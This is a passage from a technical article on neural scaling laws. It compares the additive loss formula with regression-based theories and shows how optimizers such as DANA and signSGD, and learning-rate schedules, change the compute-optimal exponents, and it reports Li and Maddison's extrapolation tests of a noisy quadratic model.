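3. The predicted loss falls as C^−0.769.

For 1,000 parameters, this means training on about 63,000 examples, well into the slow stretch, where the cross term is four times as large as either of the others. With the cross term included, the best point is at the start of that stretch:

1. 1/(N·D^0.5) = 1/D^1.25, so D = N^1.33.
2. N grows as C^0.429.
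3. The loss falls as C^−0.714.

A developer who followed the two-term advice would see the loss fall only as C^−0.692, because the cross term dominates at that allocation. Paquette and colleagues found that, in every phase, it is always better to use the compute for a larger model than to train through the part of the curve where the cross term dominates.

The two-term formula's allocation raises the loss by less than its forecast understates it. With a thousand times the compute, the best allocation divides the loss by 139 and the two-term allocation divides it by 119, which leaves the loss 16% higher than it could be. But the two-term formula predicts a division by 203, so the loss the developer gets is 70% higher than predicted.

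### How deep the conflict goes

The constant factors that the proof by Lin and colleagues leaves open can't explain the difference, because the ratio of the real loss to the two-term prediction grows as C^0.077 along the two-term allocation.

This model conflicts with an additive formula whose exponents come from the two limits, in which either data or parameters are unlimited. Developers instead fit the exponents to finished runs, and a fit can compensate for a missing term. In the example, an additive formula with β = 1.25 and α = 1.67, instead of the true size exponent of 2, gives exactly the right scaling, C^0.429 for the best size and C^−0.714 for the loss. Its errors would appear away from the best allocation. It would predict that a model trained for much longer than optimal soon stops improving, whereas in the regression model the loss keeps falling slowly.

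Real language models deviate from the additive formula in the opposite direction from Phase II. The cross term in Phase II is positive and has a positive mixed derivative, so extra parameters help less when data is plentiful. Videau and colleagues measured a negative mixed derivative, so adding a cross term like this one would move the formula away from their measurements. The time term in Phase Ib does have a negative mixed derivative, because larger models there train more slowly and have more to gain from extra data.

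In the simplified regression model of the previous section, which has no random mixing, the loss was below the sum of the two limits. In Phase II, the cross term raises the loss far above that sum. Both versions contradict additivity, but whether the additive prediction is too high or too low depends on how the learner's features relate to the directions in the data. Neither version describes a transformer, because a transformer's features change during training.

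Even in the regression model, small experiments can easily miss the difference. Paquette and colleagues trained models with 200 to 12,800 parameters on the boundary between Phases II and III, and analysed them with two methods from the Chinchilla paper. The best model size grew as C^0.508 by one method and C^0.525 by the other, while the theory predicts C^0.5. The loss exponent was 0.648, and the prediction was 0.643. They say that models with more than 1,000 parameters are usually enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponents is acceptable, but the gap between 0.385 and 0.429 in the example is smaller than that. With a day of computing on one A100 chip, they reached model sizes at which the exponents were still changing, which they offer as a warning about scaling laws based on measurements.

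### The optimizer changes the exponents

Paquette and colleagues suspected that another training algorithm could change the results in the phases where noise matters. Later work confirmed this and found that the algorithm affects the results in other phases too.

*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The loss has the same four components, but their exponents can change. Ordinary momentum, with a fixed setting, leaves the exponents unchanged. A version called DANA, whose momentum settings depend on the model's size or on how long it has trained, improves them when κ is above 0.5. With κ = 1, plain gradient descent needs about N² steps to bring a model to its limit, while the best version of DANA needs about N^1.33.

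In the worked example, the formulas from Ferbach and colleagues imply that with this version of DANA, the best model size grows as C^0.529 instead of C^0.429, and the loss falls as C^−0.882 instead of C^−0.714. For the same learning problem, then, data should grow faster than parameters with plain gradient descent but more slowly than parameters with DANA. When κ is above 0.5, the best size with this version of DANA never grows as C^0.5. For some problems with large κ, it is best to train all the way to the model's limit, which is never best with plain gradient descent in these phases. Ferbach and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, on web text. DANA improved the loss exponent there too, while ordinary momentum matched plain gradient descent.

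Developers mostly train transformers with Adam or related optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. Adam is hard to analyse, so *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies signSGD, a simpler relative that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. It also finds four terms, but the noise term no longer shrinks as training goes on, so the learning rate has to be lower for larger models.

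With the best constant learning rate, signSGD has the same compute-optimal exponents as plain gradient descent in nearly all of Phases I and II, including the worked example, so changing the optimizer does not remove the conflict with the two-term formula. In most of Phases III and IV, signSGD does better and the best model is larger. For example, with κ = 1 and λ = 1.25, the best size grows as C^0.556 instead of C^0.5, and the loss falls as C^−0.778 instead of C^−0.75. This weakens the case for C^0.5 as a universal law. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same law as signSGD, and the exponents they measured for Adam in the regression model matched that law well.

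The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the algorithm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, added noise to the correct answers and derived a law for the loss at every point in training:

L ≈ floor + size term + learning term + accumulated noise

The accumulated noise depends on the whole schedule, because later updates gradually remove the noise from earlier ones. This law has no separate cross term. For κ = 1 and λ = 0, the best reducible loss falls as C^−0.25 with a constant learning rate, and roughly as C^−0.33, apart from logarithmic factors, if the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and then drops. The paper also uses the law to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

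Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws for a Random Feature Model*, calculated the best learning rate schedule for a learner that has exactly the first N directions. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.75, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as 1/D^0.556 with the best constant learning rate and as 1/D^0.714 with the best schedule. Their equations contain another link between size and data, because directions the model has no room for affect each update in the same way as noise in the answers, so a smaller model trains with noisier updates.

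Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that schedules don't improve the exponents of plain gradient descent in Phases I and II. The two findings are compatible because the answers in Kim and colleagues' model contain no noise, so the noise in the updates fades as the loss falls and a schedule has less of it to remove.

In all this work, the exponents depend on the training method as well as the data. The α and β in a fitted additive formula therefore may not apply to a different optimizer or schedule, even if the text and architecture stay the same.

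### A noisy model tested on language models

Li and Maddison turned this kind of theory into a practical tool, the noisy quadratic system. With the noise included and the learning rate absorbed into Q and R, its full equation is:

L = E + Σ(n > N) P/n^p + Σ(n ≤ N) (P/n^p) · (1 − Q/n^q)^(2K) + Σ(n ≤ N) Σ(k ≤ K) QR/(S · n^(q+r)) · (1 − Q/n^q)^(2K−2k)

K is the number of updates, and S is the batch size in text sequences. The last sum is the noise term. Update k adds a random error to each direction, and the K − k updates after it shrink that error, so noise from the end of training contributes most. Doubling the batch size halves this term.

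The system has seven constants to fit: E, P, p, Q, q, R and r. Because it keeps exactly the first N directions, it has no cross term from random mixing. Li and Maddison also adjust the learning rate for layer normalization, a standard component that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size but makes each update less effective as the weights grow. The system needed this adjustment to predict runs with small batches.

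The additive formula omits batch size, so it gives the same loss for a billion tokens no matter how a developer divides them into updates.

Li and Maddison first checked how well the additive formula extrapolates on the recovered Chinchilla runs. When they fitted it to all the IsoFLOP runs, it described them well, including those with the largest budgets. When they fitted it only to runs with little compute, it was clearly worse at predicting runs with up to 50 times as much.

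These runs don't cover a wide enough range for a harder test, so they trained language models of their own, with up to 2 billion parameters. For the widest test, they fitted both formulas to runs of at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations and predicted runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁹. They also tried a smaller gap, and a second family of models on different text. The table converts their scores into approximate average errors, in percent:

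| Held-out runs | Most compute, relative to the fitted runs | Additive formula | Noisy quadratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main family, varied model sizes | 1,024 times | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Main family, varied model sizes | 64 times | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Main family, varied batch sizes | 16 times | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| Second family, varied model sizes | 6 times | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Second family, varied batch sizes | 6 times | 8.8 | 8.3 |

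In the widest test, the additive formula was more accurate than the noisy quadratic system on the runs used for fitting, with an error of about 0.9% against 2.9%. A close fit to existing runs was thus a poor guide to accuracy on larger ones. The noisy quadratic system's error was nearly the same on the fitted and held-out runs, so its extra constants don't seem to have caused overfitting.

The additive formula was good enough for moderate extrapolation. The two formulas were comparable up to about 20 times the compute of the fitted runs, but the additive formula's errors grew quickly from about 100 times onward. Hoffmann and colleagues had to extrapolate well beyond 20 times when they planned Chinchilla from their IsoFLOP runs.

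The tests don't show that the missing noise term caused the additive formula's errors. The noisy quadratic system also combines size and training time differently, and that alone could improve extrapolation. Videau and colleagues cut the extrapolation error considerably with one coupling exponent and no noise term, but Li and Maddison don't compare their system with a formula of that kind. They also fitted their system to extra runs with varied batch sizes. This wasn't unfair to the additive formula, because its error rose when they included the same runs in its fit. The main family's models were also unusual, with a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and sequences of 128 tokens.

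Because the system includes batch size, a developer can use it to plan training when memory or training time is limited as well as compute, which the additive formula can't do. Li and Maddison used the system's predictions to choose the model size, batch size and number of updates under such limits, and the choices were close to the best ones they found by training. The system handles the learning rate less well, since changing it affected the predicted loss more than it affected the losses of real language models.

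The fitted constants also suggest which phase language models might be in. In the notation of the regression model, q equals 2κ and p equals 2κ + 2λ. For models trained with Adam, Li and Maddison found q = 0.59 and p = 1.12, which gives κ ≈ 0.30 and λ ≈ 0.27. For models trained with plain gradient descent, κ is about 0.35 and λ about 0.22. Both pairs are in Phase Ib, where there is no cross term and the best model size grows as C^0.5. This is only a hint, because a system without a cross term can't provide evidence of one. The floor is also poorly determined, since it was 0.45 with Adam and 1.12 with plain gradient descent on the same text.
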